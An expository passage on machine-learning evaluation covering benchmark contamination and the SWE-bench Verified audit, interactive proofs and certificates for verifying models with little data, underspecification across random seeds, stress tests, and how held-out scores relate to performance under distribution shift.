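Even if no model has seen the exact test questions, one may have seen more similar material than another. Hardt compares such a model to a weaker student who has crammed for an exam. The proposed remedy is to train every model on the same practice material just before the test, so that all are equally prepared. But this requires permission to train the models, and it does not erase answers a model has memorised.

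A company can look for contamination by searching its training data for the test questions, although a simple search misses rewordings and translations. Some test makers make this easier by putting a canary string, a distinctive sequence of characters, in every file. The company can then filter out any page that contains the string, but will miss copies of the questions that leave it out.

Outsiders can compare a model's scores on questions written before and after its training data were collected. A sharp drop on the newer questions suggests contamination, though those questions may be harder. Outsiders can also prompt the model to reproduce the test. If it does, the test was almost certainly in its training data. If it doesn't, that proves little, because a different prompt might have worked.

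### The decline of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was for a time one of the most widely used tests of programming ability. It consists of 500 problems that users reported in 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the code as it was before the repair, and has to fix the problem. Automated tests that the model doesn't see then check the result. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes removing each project's later history, which contains the original human repair, and cutting off network access before testing a model. These precautions don't help if the model saw the repair in training.

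OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a version of the SWE-bench benchmark, in 2024, after software engineers reviewed 1,699 problems and removed faulty ones. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended that other developers do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives faulty tests and contamination as the reasons.

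Engineers audited 138 problems that an earlier OpenAI model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one test looked for a function called "get_annotation", a name that doesn't appear in the problem description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that nobody had asked for, such as fixes for two other bugs.

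The auditors chose problems that a model had struggled with, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. But it amounts to 82 flawed problems, which is at least 16% of the 500, compared with Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5 to 10%. A model that fixed every problem correctly but could not guess the hidden requirements might score only about 84%. The best published score at the time of the audit was 80.9%.

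Some models seemed to have information about the hidden requirements anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a setting called "edit_only", which the description did not ask for. The model's written reasoning included that setting and roughly which version of the software had introduced it.

OpenAI then used GPT-5 to prompt three other models about each problem for up to 15 turns, to draw out what they had memorized. Another model graded the answers, and a separate check confirmed that GPT-5's prompts had not revealed too much. All three models could reproduce some of the material. Given a fragment of one description, GPT-5.2 produced the exact repair. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash gave details of a problem from its identification number alone.

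OpenAI found evidence that models were more likely to solve problems they had been trained on, but this does not establish how many points contamination added to each model's score. Contamination and overly strict tests also make each other worse. If a test accepts only a function with a name that the problem statement does not mention, a model trained on the original repair will pass more often than a model that programs better but was not trained on it.

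The tests could also be too lenient. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed solutions that had passed and would have rejected many of them. Brand and Denain point out in their review of the benchmark that even a clean version would have covered a narrow range of work, mostly simple bug fixes in well-known projects.

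### Private and newly written tests

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. The same kind of questioning found fewer and milder cases of contamination in it, and no model reproduced a complete repair from memory. But OpenAI reports results on the public part of that benchmark, which future models may also be trained on.

A more lasting solution is to keep the questions private. For GDPval, another OpenAI benchmark, professionals write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the answers. OpenAI calls this approach resource-intensive but increasingly necessary.

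Keeping a test set private has drawbacks besides the expense. Outsiders cannot check a hidden answer key, and it may be as faulty as a public one, as BIRD's hidden key seems to be. If a model runs only on its developer's servers, the tester has to send the questions there and trust the developer not to train on them. Keeping the questions secret also does not prevent adaptive reuse, because anyone who can see the scores can carry out the random-list attack.

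Writing new questions for each round avoids most of these problems, but makes it harder to compare scores over time. Recht and colleagues carefully followed a documented procedure and still produced a noticeably harder test. Whoever replaces a test therefore also has to run the older models on the new questions, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a lower score means a worse model or a harder test.

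## When checking a model takes less data than training it

A held-out test needs new labelled examples, and people who buy a model often have few. The company that trained the model usually has many more, but it also has a reason to overstate how good the model is. In *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (2020), Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues ask whether a buyer can use the company's help, without trusting it, to confirm that a model is good with fewer examples than it takes to train one. P versus NP also compares finding a solution with checking one, but it concerns computation, while they mostly count examples.

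### PAC verification

They call their framework PAC verification. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", the standard theoretical definition of successful learning from examples. The definition starts from a class H, which is a fixed collection of models, such as all the networks of one design. L_D(h) is the risk of a model h over the data distribution D, and L_D(H) is the lowest risk that the class can offer. A model h is good enough if

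L_D(h) ≤ L_D(H) + e

where e is a margin that the buyer chooses. If the best model in the class is wrong 4% of the time and e is 1%, any model that is wrong at most 5% of the time will do.

The company plays the prover, which proposes a model, and the buyer plays the verifier, which accepts or rejects it. Each can draw examples from D, and they can exchange messages. The protocol has to meet two conditions:

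- Completeness: if the prover follows the protocol, the verifier will very probably accept a model that is good enough.
- Soundness: whatever the prover does, and however much computing power it has, the verifier will very probably not accept a model that falls short.

A verifier could meet both conditions by ignoring the prover and training a model itself, so the protocol is useful only if the verifier needs fewer examples than training would, or examples that are easier to obtain.

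### When 15% could be excellent or poor

Checking is easy when the buyer knows in advance that the class contains a nearly perfect model. Suppose e is 10% and some model in the class has a risk of at most 5%. The buyer tests the proposed model on about 15,000 fresh examples and accepts it if it gets at most 9% of them wrong. By Hoeffding's inequality, this test accepts a model with a risk of 8% or less at least 90% of the time, and rejects one with a risk above 10% at least 90% of the time.

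Checking takes the same 15,000 examples for any class of models, but the number needed for training grows with the class's VC dimension, d, the largest number of inputs that models in the class can label in every possible way. Training needs on the order of d/e examples here, and d can be arbitrarily large, so the gap between checking and training has no limit.

Usually nobody knows how good the best model in the class is. Suppose a proposed model is wrong 15% of the time. The verifier can measure this with a held-out test, but Goldwasser and colleagues point out that 15% could be very good or very poor for the class. To tell which, the verifier needs to know something about every other model in the class, including those nobody has trained.

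A buyer who only wants to know whether 15% is tolerable can stop at the held-out test, but one who wants to know whether the company could have done much better can use PAC verification.

### A certificate for one threshold

The prover can supply evidence that every model in the class makes many mistakes. Goldwasser and colleagues call this evidence a certificate of loss, and their simplest example uses thresholds. A detector might, for instance, measure the loudness of a recording on a scale from 0 to 1 and answer "noise" below some threshold t and "speech" at t or above. The class contains one model for each possible t.

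The company proposes t = 0.5, and the model turns out to be wrong 15% of the time. Half of its mistakes are quiet speech and half are loud noise. The company also sends a certificate, which consists of two loudness levels, a and b, with a no greater than b. Here both are 0.5. They pick out two sets of recordings:

- A contains the speech quieter than a, which makes up 7.5% of all recordings.
- B contains the noise at least as loud as b, which also makes up 7.5%.

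Every threshold misclassifies all of A or all of B. If t is below a, the detector classifies everything at a or louder as speech, so it is wrong on all of B. If t is a or higher, it classifies everything quieter than a as noise, so it is wrong on all of A. Every model in the class therefore has a risk of at least 7.5%.

The buyer still has to check that the two sets are as large as the company says. About 22,000 labelled recordings are enough to measure both shares to within 1 percentage point with 95% confidence. The buyer doesn't need to know how the company found a and b.

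The certificate proves only that the best possible risk is at least 7.5%, not 15%, so the proposed model could be up to about twice as bad as the best one. This happens if all the quiet speech lies between 0.4 and 0.5, with no noise in that range. Then t = 0.4 gets all the speech right and has a risk of only 7.5%, yet the certificate for t = 0.5 passes the same checks. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that there is always a certificate for a lower bound of half the best possible risk, so their guarantee is L_D(h) ≤ 2L_D(H) + e.

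For a single threshold, the buyer needs about as many recordings to check the certificate as to find a good t.

### Many thresholds at once

Checking takes less data than training when the class is larger. Suppose the recordings come from d types of microphone and the detector has a separate threshold for each. Training takes a number of examples proportional to d, because examples from one type don't help set the thresholds for the others. The certificate is a list of d small certificates, each with its own two sets and the share of recordings that the company says those sets contain.

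Measuring all 2d shares separately would take as much data as training. But the buyer only has to find out whether the list of claimed shares as a whole is close to the truth, which takes roughly √d examples for a fixed e. The birthday problem gives some intuition. In a group of 23 people, two are more likely than not to share a birthday, even though there are 365 possible days. Repeats appear long before every possible outcome has been seen, and their frequency is evidence about the whole distribution.

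The saving comes from the prover. Goldwasser and colleagues rule out two other explanations. The guarantee being looser by a factor of 2 doesn't explain the saving, because training to that looser standard still takes about d/log d examples. Nor could the buyer have saved data by estimating the best possible risk alone, since that also takes about d/log d examples.

The original bound is not practical. It grows as √d log d / e⁶, while training needs about d/e². At e = 10%, ignoring constants, checking takes less data than training only above about 60 billion thresholds. The prover also needs more data than it would for training alone. Goldwasser and colleagues expected that the e⁶ could become e², and later work achieved this for a closely related class, models that answer "yes" inside any of d intervals and "no" elsewhere. *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms* (Mutreja and Shafer,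 2023) gave a protocol for this class that needs about √d/e^2.5 examples and removes the factor of 2 from the guarantee. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto, 2026) reduced the number of examples to √d/e².

### The limit on the saving

Mutreja and Shafer also proved that no protocol can do much better. For any class with VC dimension d, the verifier needs at least on the order of √d/e² labelled examples, so a prover can at best reduce the dependence on d to its square root.

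The proof uses two situations that look almost the same. Both use d inputs that the class can label in every possible way. In the first situation, every label is a fair coin flip, so every model is wrong half the time. In the second, each coin is slightly biased in a hidden direction, and the model that matches all the biases is wrong only 50% − e of the time. A verifier should accept a model with a risk of 50% in the first situation and reject it in the second.

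The prover can't help the verifier tell the two situations apart. An honest prover in the first has nothing to reveal, since the labels are coin flips, and a dishonest prover in the second can send exactly the same messages. The verifier therefore has to detect the biases in its own data, which is known to take about √d/e² examples.

For a class with a VC dimension of 100 million and a margin of 1 point, the formula gives about 100 million examples for checking a model, ignoring constants, while training takes about a trillion. An ordinary held-out test needs only 18,400 examples to measure the risk of any one model to within 1 point. Almost all the extra data in the check is used to find out how good the other models in the class are.

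For some classes of models, the prover hardly helps. Goldwasser and colleagues construct a class with about d² possible inputs, where every model answers 0 on exactly half of the inputs and 1 on the other half. Suppose the correct answer is always 1. Each model is wrong on the half where it answers 0, so the best model is the one whose zeros fall on the rarest inputs. To check a proposed model, the verifier has to find out which inputs are rare, and this takes on the order of d examples, the same as training up to logarithmic factors.

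Between these extremes, the savings can be modest. Bun and colleagues have a protocol for models that answer "yes" inside any of k separate rectangles. The number of examples it needs grows as k^(6/7), which for a million rectangles is about 139,000 instead of a million. In two dimensions, the bound also includes a factor of (log k)², which is about 190 for a million rectangles and more than cancels the saving.

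### Saving labels instead of examples

Recordings are often cheap, while labels cost money. Gur, Jahanara and colleagues (2024), in *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning*, describe a protocol in which the buyer needs few labels however complicated the class is. With e = 5% and 95% confidence, it works like this:

1. The buyer collects a large pile of recordings, pays for labels on about 590 of them, and shuffles these in among the rest.
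2. The company labels the whole pile and proposes a model.
3. The buyer compares the company's labels with the 590 known ones and rejects the proposal if any differ. The company can't tell which recordings the buyer will check. If it has mislabelled more than 0.6% of the pile, the buyer will catch it at least 97.5% of the time.
4. The company proves that its model is close to the best in the class on the labelled pile.

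This is consistent with the lower bound, because the pile still has to contain about d/e² recordings. The protocol also assumes that each input has one fixed label, so it wouldn't work on ambiguous photographs, such as some of those in ImageNet.

Someone also has to search the class for the model that does best on the pile. In Gur and colleagues' version, the company does this search, and the only known method can take exponential time for broad classes. In an earlier version by Goldwasser and colleagues, the buyer does it. Gur and colleagues treat their result partly as a warning that PAC verification becomes trivial if an honest prover may use unlimited computing power.

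Goldwasser and colleagues had already used hidden questions to help a verifier that has only random examples get a good model for a class of functions it could not have learned alone. Such functions are easy to learn for someone who can ask for the label of any input, but researchers believe they are infeasible to learn from random examples. In the protocol, the verifier asks the prover to look up the labels of chosen inputs, and hides random examples with known labels among its questions.

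### Proof that training ran as promised

In the last step of the labelling protocol, the buyer and the company both know exactly which data is involved, so the question becomes whether a computation was done correctly. Cryptographers have general methods for proving that a computer ran a given program correctly on given data. A company could, in principle, use one to prove that it had trained a network exactly as promised.

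Goldwasser and colleagues explain why a proof of correct training would not show that the network is any good. The proof would be just as valid if the company had used skewed or low-quality data, on purpose or by accident. Even flawless training on the dictation company's recordings could produce a recogniser that fails on a third of the call centre's calls.

Good data would not guarantee a good model either, since training can go exactly to plan and still get stuck on a poor one. A company could even promise to use anti-cross-validation, which keeps the candidate that does worst on held-out data, and then prove that it had done so.

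Such a proof can stop a company from charging for a long training run and delivering the result of a short one. But it covers only a fixed program and a fixed dataset, and the buyer wants to know about a distribution that neither determines.

### Certificates that each user can check

In most of these protocols, the company has to answer each buyer's questions, which is a lot of work for a company with millions of users. One user may not want to rely on another's check, because their data may differ. *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (Ngo and Kim, 2026) proposes that the company publish one certificate with the model, which each user can check against their own distribution.

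Their method applies to learning algorithms that use data only to estimate averages. Such an algorithm might estimate what share of recordings contain speech, then use the result to choose what to estimate next. Gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, can work this way. At each step, it estimates the direction in which a small change in the weights would reduce the loss on average. For an algorithm that makes no random choices, the method has three steps.

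1. The company runs the algorithm on its own data and publishes the model with a list of every question and answer.
2. The user runs the same algorithm but takes the answers from the list. If the algorithm asks a question that is not on the list, or ends with a different model, the user rejects the certificate.
3. The user estimates all the averages from their own data and rejects the certificate if any published answer is too far off.

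The user needs much less data than the company because all the questions are fixed before the user draws any data. The number of examples needed to check k answers therefore grows only as log k. The company's algorithm chooses each question after seeing earlier answers, and reusing data in this way makes the number grow as √k, even with the best known methods. The user can check a million answers to within 1 percentage point, with 95% confidence, using about 87,500 examples, which is less than five times as many as checking one answer takes.

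If the certificate passes, the model is very probably as good for the user as the algorithm guarantees, however much the user's distribution differs from the one the company trained it on. A rejection is harder to interpret, because Ngo and Kim's guarantee that an honest certificate will pass applies only when the two distributions are the same. A call centre might reject a dictation company's certificate because one average in its data differs from the company's, even though the model would have worked well on its calls.

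The guarantee is also only as strong as the algorithm's own guarantee. Some algorithms provably find a model close to the best in their class, but many that people use in practice have no such guarantee. For these, Mutreja and Shafer suggest the weaker goal of showing that the model is about as good as the one a named algorithm would have produced on the user's distribution. That may satisfy a user who knows that the algorithm usually works well.

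Ngo and Kim acknowledge that the user has to run the whole algorithm again, so checking takes about as much computing as training. If the algorithm makes random choices, a dishonest company could also pick the ones that suit it. Their solution derives the random choices from an idealised hash function, but it works only if the algorithm makes them in a small, fixed number of rounds. The usual way of training neural networks does not meet this condition, because it picks a new random batch of examples at every step.

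They also show that a shortcut is unlikely for checking that a model is close to the best in its class. Checking k averages takes about log k examples, but Mutreja and Shafer proved that the verifier needs at least about √d examples, so k must be at least about 2^√d. If the VC dimension d is 10,000, that is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰ averages. The bound covers a broad family of protocols based on averages, including interactive ones.

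### Two competing provers

Some checks are expensive because each correct answer is expensive to obtain. In *Refereed Learning*, Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2026) describe a researcher with two models that predict how proteins interact. To find out which model is right about a given protein, the researcher may have to make the protein, purify it and image it with an electron microscope. They show that one such experiment can be enough to choose between the models if the researcher can consult two provers and at least one of them is honest.

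In the simplest version, the researcher draws a random sample of proteins and sends the list to both provers. Each reports what the two models predict and what really happens. If the reports agree, they are correct, because one of the provers is honest. If they differ, the researcher checks one disputed value. This exposes the liar, so the researcher can use all of the other prover's answers. With a single untrusted prover and a margin of 1 point, the researcher would need about 100 experiments using Goldwasser and colleagues' method, ignoring constants. An honest prover still has to know the true answers for the sample.

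Random samples work badly when both models are nearly perfect. If they disagree on one protein in a billion, a sample of a few thousand will almost certainly contain no disagreement. Canetti and colleagues have a protocol that finds the disagreements in this case. It relies on a method for checking a very large sum.

Suppose there are eight possible inputs and the models disagree on three of them, but a dishonest prover says four. The researcher asks for the count in each half, and the dishonest prover says two and two. The true counts are two and one, so the honest prover points to the second half. The dishonest prover then splits its false two into one and one, and the honest prover points to the quarter where the true count is zero. One more split leaves a single input on which the dishonest prover claims the models disagree. The researcher runs both models on it and sees that they agree.

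If a total is false, at least one of its halves must also be false, so the liar will be caught. Each round halves the number of inputs, so 100 rounds are enough for 2¹⁰⁰ inputs. The researcher can use such sums to randomly draw inputs on which the two models disagree, then choose the model that is right more often. Its error rate will very probably be at most 1 + ε times that of the better model. The researcher can make ε as small as they like, but a smaller ε requires more disagreements. When some errors are worse than others, the factor rises to 3 + ε.

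This protocol requires the researcher to be able to look up the true answer for any input they choose, and to know how probable any given input is. Canetti and colleagues prove that a researcher who lacks either ability needs at least about 1/η samples to choose correctly to within a margin of η. For example, suppose one model is perfect and the other is wrong on one input in a million. A dishonest prover can claim the reverse, and the researcher can't refute this with random labelled examples until one of the rare inputs turns up, which takes about a million examples.

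An honest prover may also need an exponential amount of computation, even if it can read both models' code. As with neural network verifiers, this is because a fast general method would also solve 3-SAT quickly. However, Canetti and colleagues give an efficient version for models that each depend on only a few known parts of the input.

The assumption that one prover is honest is easier to defend when the provers are rivals, such as two companies that each want to sell their own model. Competing parties with financial reasons to tell the truth already use a related protocol commercially to check ordinary computations. But if both companies benefit from the same false answer, they may both give it, leaving the researcher with no dispute to investigate.

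### What the verifier still has to supply

All of these protocols give the verifier some access to the distribution or to the true answers, because a seller's messages are not enough. Suppose a call centre has no recordings and knows nothing else about its callers. A seller could honestly convince a dictation company to buy model 1, then send the call centre the same messages. If the call centre decides from those messages alone, it will accept model 1 as often as the dictation company would. More computing power or better cryptography would not change this.

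How much access a verifier needs depends on what it is checking. *Verification of Statistical Properties* (Canonne, Polgar and colleagues, 2026) considers a buyer who wants to check a dataset instead of a model. If each record is one of k possible kinds, confirming that all kinds are equally common takes about √k of the buyer's own samples, even with a prover's help. The paper calls it "deeply unrealistic" in many cases to expect that many samples from someone who is trying to buy the data.

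A buyer can confirm the opposite, that the kinds are far from equally common, with only a fixed number of samples, however large k is. In a blind test, for example, the buyer flips a coin to decide whether to show the seller a record from the dataset or a kind picked at random. A seller who knows the dataset well can guess which it was more often than chance if the dataset is far from uniform, but nobody can if it is uniform. A few dozen rounds may be enough to tell the difference. Buyers are more likely to want this confirmation than proof of uniformity, since few people pay for uniform noise, but they still need a few samples that they trust.

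These protocols are far from practical for large models. Savings have been proven for classes such as thresholds, intervals, rectangles and some simple kinds of logical circuit, none of which is close to a modern neural network. Ngo and Kim's scheme comes closest, because it covers a plain form of gradient descent. If VGG-16, which has 138 million weights, were trained for a million steps without random choices, and each step required one average per weight, a user could check all the answers to within 1 point with about 180,000 examples. But the certificate would fill more than 100 terabytes, and the user would have to repeat the entire training run.

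## What a good test score leaves open

A properly run held-out test with plenty of fresh, correctly labelled examples estimates a model's average loss over the distribution the examples came from. But two models can have the same average loss there and behave very differently on other inputs. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models with about equally good held-out scores (*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, 2020). The scores alone give a developer no reason to prefer one of these models to another.

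### Two epidemics that start the same way

Their simplest example is an epidemic forecast. The standard model divides people into those who can still catch the disease, those who are infected and those who have recovered. If s and i are the shares of the population that are susceptible and infected, then i changes each day by about

b × s × i − i/T

where b is the transmission rate and T is the average number of days for which a person stays infectious. The first term counts new infections and the second counts recoveries.

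In the first weeks almost everybody is susceptible, so s is close to 1 and infections grow exponentially at a rate of b − 1/T. Early case counts therefore determine b − 1/T, but not b or T separately. These two pairs of values fit the same early counts:

| | b = 0.3, T = 10 | b = 0.7, T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Early growth rate per day | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Time for cases to double | 3.5 days | 3.5 days |
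| People infected by each early case (b × T) | 3 | 1.4 |
| Share of the population infected at the peak | 30% | 4.5% |

Infections peak when recoveries equal new infections, which happens when s has fallen to 1/(b × T). By then, two thirds of the population have caught the disease with the first pair, but only 29% with the second. The share infected at the peak is 1 − (1 + ln(bT))/(bT), which gives the last row of the table.

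Holding back some of the early counts as a test set would not help, because both pairs predict them equally well. In D'Amour and colleagues' simulation, the forecast depended on the arbitrary value of T at which the program started its search. A different kind of evidence can show which pair is right. If doctors observe that patients stay infectious for ten days, b has to be 0.3.

### Fifty classifiers that differ only in the random seed

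Neural networks often have more weights than training examples, which leaves much more undetermined than in the epidemic model. Training also involves random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. A number called the random seed fixes these choices.

In 2020, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. They also trained BiT, a larger network pretrained on another huge image collection, further on ImageNet 30 separate times. They tested all 80 models on ordinary ImageNet photographs, on badly corrupted versions of them, and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects in varied positions and settings. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets, in percentage points.

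| Test images | ResNet-50 (50 copies) | BiT (30 copies) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 copies' scores varied about 24 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. If the scores followed a bell curve, the best and worst of the 50 copies would typically be about 11 points apart. The ordinary ImageNet score did not reliably predict which copy would score best on corrupted images, since every correlation between the two was compatible with zero. The increase in variation was smaller on ObjectNet and for changes in brightness.

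The same paper examined a model that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Ten versions differed only in the random starting point of their final stage of training. Their accuracy varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set, and the smaller number of images (287 against 3,712) could not fully explain the difference. Two versions gave similarly reliable probabilities for each of the four familiar cameras, but their reliability clearly differed for the new one.

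These failures differ from a more familiar kind, in which a misleading clue improves the test score. Surgeons often draw ink marks around skin lesions that worry them, and one classifier learned to rely on the ink. Any model that ignored the marks would have scored worse on that data, so retraining with another seed would probably have produced the same fault. In an underspecified problem, some of the top-scoring models may behave well, but the training procedure cannot distinguish them from the others.

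### Six speech recognisers

Newer systems show the same effect. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) took a speech recogniser built on a language model with 2 billion parameters and trained it further on 460 hours of audiobook recordings. They did this six times with different seeds, each time from the same weights, so the seed could affect only things like the order of the recordings and which units the program randomly switched off during training.

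On held-out audiobook recordings, the six versions' word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points. On Common Voice, a collection of recordings made by volunteers, they differed by up to 8.57 points. A developer who chose the version with the lowest error rate on audiobooks would have picked the one with the highest on Common Voice, though a lead of a few hundredths of a point is hardly worth acting on. With a model four times as large and three seeds, the spread was 0.06 points on audiobooks and 2.66 on Common Voice.

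Ordinary error bars don't show this. In another dataset, Fair-Speech, Black speakers had the highest error rate of any ethnic group, and that rate varied by 4.68 points between seeds. The 95% confidence interval for a single version was only 1.76 points wide, because it accounts for the choice of test recordings but not the choice of seed. This matters most to researchers who want to say that one training method treats speakers more equally than another. It matters less to someone buying a finished recogniser, who can test the particular set of weights they get.

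The seed had a weaker effect when the training data grew from 460 to 960 hours of recordings. Ginjala and colleagues compared this effect with that of changing how strongly the system compresses the audio. With 460 hours, the seed mattered more than compression on 23 of 30 measures of inequality between groups of speakers, and with 960 hours it mattered more on only 6. Quantity alone probably doesn't explain the change, because the added recordings were also more varied, and going from 100 to 460 hours of clean audiobook recordings had increased the variation between seeds by more than a third. Even 960 hours is small by industrial standards, so the experiment doesn't show how large the effect is in the biggest commercial systems.

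### Stress tests

A developer who cares about a particular behaviour can test it directly. D'Amour and colleagues describe a stress test as a check on specially chosen inputs that could show that a model fails a stated requirement. Their three kinds of stress test compare subgroups, change the distribution or use matched pairs of inputs.

A subgroup test splits the ordinary test set and compares the scores of the parts. Suppose a recogniser gets 95% of recordings right overall, but 96% for most speakers and 76% for the one speaker in twenty who has a Glasgow accent. The split reveals a problem that the overall score hides, provided that somebody recorded which speakers have the accent and there are enough of them. A test set of 2,000 recordings would contain about 100 with the accent, too few to measure the error rate for these speakers to better than about 14 points by Hoeffding's inequality.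 D'Amour and colleagues had too few examples of one subgroup when they compared ten versions of a model that identifies skin conditions. For one skin type, with 798 images, the versions differed more than chance would easily explain. For another, they had only 109 images and could not draw a conclusion.

A shift test uses examples from a distribution that differs from the training distribution in a known way, as with the corrupted photographs and the new retinal camera. It measures how much accuracy a model loses in that setting, but not why, and we learn little from it about other settings. Among the ResNet-50 copies, accuracy on one kind of corruption was only weakly related to accuracy on another.

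A matched-pair test changes one thing about an input and checks whether the output responds as it should. The volume test for a speech recogniser is an example, and like other metamorphic tests it does not need the correct transcript. D'Amour and colleagues used matched pairs to test 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, that they had trained to score how similar two sentences are. For a range of professions, they compared a sentence such as "a doctor is walking" with "a woman is walking" and with "a man is walking". They then calculated, for each version, the correlation between the difference in the two scores and the share of women in each profession in the United States. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, although all the versions were about equally good at the ordinary task. Matched pairs can therefore show what a model relies on even when its average score looks fine.

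Somebody has to think of a requirement before anyone can test for it. One of D'Amour and colleagues' examples is a model that predicts acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead from hospital records. Hospitals usually take routine blood samples in the morning, and doctors order extra ones at other times for patients they are watching closely. A model can therefore learn from the time of a blood test as well as from its result. To check for this, D'Amour and colleagues shifted the times in the records and removed the blood tests that were not directly relevant to the diagnosis. The 15 versions of the model became less accurate, and their scores spread further apart. Only someone who knows how a ward works would think of this check. The problem may be easy to fix once it is known, since in a preliminary experiment a version trained without the time stamps did just as well on the ordinary test.

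A developer can't learn which features a model should rely on just by studying the training data more closely. *Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) gives the example of photographs in which birds nearly always appear in natural surroundings. A model can label these correctly from the bird's shape or from the background, but only shape will work for a bird in a street. For traffic signs, a developer might sensibly want the model to give colour priority over shape, so the right preference depends on the task.

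A program can at least show when the data allow more than one good solution. Teney and colleagues train several models on the same data and penalise them for responding to the same changes in the input, which pushes them to use different clues. If the models all score well, the data don't determine which one to keep, so someone has to choose using knowledge of the task or examples from the new setting.

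### When better scores carry over

There is good evidence that ordinary test scores can be useful outside the distribution they come from. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, and tested each one on examples like its training data and on examples from a different distribution. In many cases the two accuracies rose together so regularly that one nearly determined the other.

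The table shows how well a straight line fits the results. An R² of 1 means every model lies exactly on the line. The fits use a scale that stretches differences near 0% and 100%.

| Trained on | Also tested on | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | A rebuilt test set, CIFAR-10.2 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet photographs | The rebuilt ImageNet test set | 0.996 |
| Satellite images from 2002–2013 | The worst-scoring region in 2016–2018 | 0.984 |
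| Wildlife camera photographs | Cameras in new places, for networks pre-trained on ImageNet | 0.881 |
| Wildlife camera photographs | Cameras in new places, for networks trained from scratch | 0.536 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | The same photographs with random noise added | 0.44 |

Accuracy usually fell in the new setting, but predictably. More recent work finds the same pattern. *CNS-Bench* (2025), a test of image classifiers under gradually worsening conditions, found that larger models coped better, and that their higher accuracy on normal images was enough to explain this. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) takes the pattern for granted in language models and removes the effect of ordinary accuracy before comparing the models' results on different shifted test sets.

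Miller and colleagues offer a partial explanation using a simplified problem. Each input is a list of d numbers, the two classes form two clouds of points, and each model separates the clouds with a flat boundary. In the new setting, the clouds have moved partly in a random direction. When d is large, a random direction is almost at right angles to the direction a given model uses to separate the classes, so this part of the move hardly affects that model. The remaining changes affect all the models in the same way, which keeps them close to a line. The typical distance from the line shrinks in proportion to 1/√d.

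The explanation fails if the shift affects something that one model relies on and another does not. D'Amour and colleagues calculated, for a different simplified network, that a small shift aimed at one model can triple its error while barely affecting another model that scores the same on ordinary data.

The same thing can happen with real data. Miller and colleagues trained models to find breast cancer in images of tissue from several hospitals, then tested them on images from a hospital not in the training data. Hospitals differ in how they stain and photograph tissue. Among models that were right 95% of the time on the familiar hospitals, accuracy on the new one ranged from about 50%, no better than a coin flip, to 95%.

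The two sets of findings can be reconciled. In the experiment with corrupted photographs, BiT had a higher ordinary score than ResNet-50 and also did better in every other row of the table, as Miller and colleagues' line would predict. But the copies of each network had almost equal ordinary scores, and those scores were a poor guide to how the copies compared in other conditions. So a gap of ten points on an ordinary test is decent evidence about other conditions, but a gap of a tenth of a point is close to worthless. To use the line to predict accuracy in a new setting, a developer also needs labelled examples from that setting to find out where the line runs.

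The line may also hide failures, because it describes an average over the new test set. Suppose a better model gains 10 points on 60% of the new examples and loses 5 points on the other 40%. Its overall score rises by 4 points, which hides the loss. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm that looks for such groups. In widely used test sets, it found groups in which higher accuracy in the original setting went with lower accuracy in the new one, and these sometimes made up more than half of the examples from the new setting. Such a search will find a few groups by luck, but these were also coherent in meaning. According to MIT IMES's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, the researchers also separated out examples that were just hard to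 classify.

The choice of test sets may also make models look better than they are. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that many shifted test sets leave out the harmful shifts they are meant to represent, such as when the background stops matching the bird. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can reverse the relationship, so that models with better ordinary scores do worse elsewhere.

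### From a score to a claim

People usually use test scores to judge how a model will perform outside the test. They want to know whether a recogniser that scores 90% can transcribe a hospital's letters, or whether a language model that passes a law exam can do legal work. Psychologists face a similar problem when they use a questionnaire to measure personality, which nobody can observe directly. They say such a test needs construct validity, which *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) defines as the degree to which a score provides evidence for claims about the thing the test is meant to measure.

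Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, give a philosophical account of how to get from a score to a claim. A score never supports a substantial claim by itself, but only together with assumptions. They write this as

M(F) ∧ A → I

where M(F) stands for the measured scores of a set of models F, A for the assumptions and I for the conclusion. The procedure they recommend has four steps:

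1. State precisely what you want to conclude.
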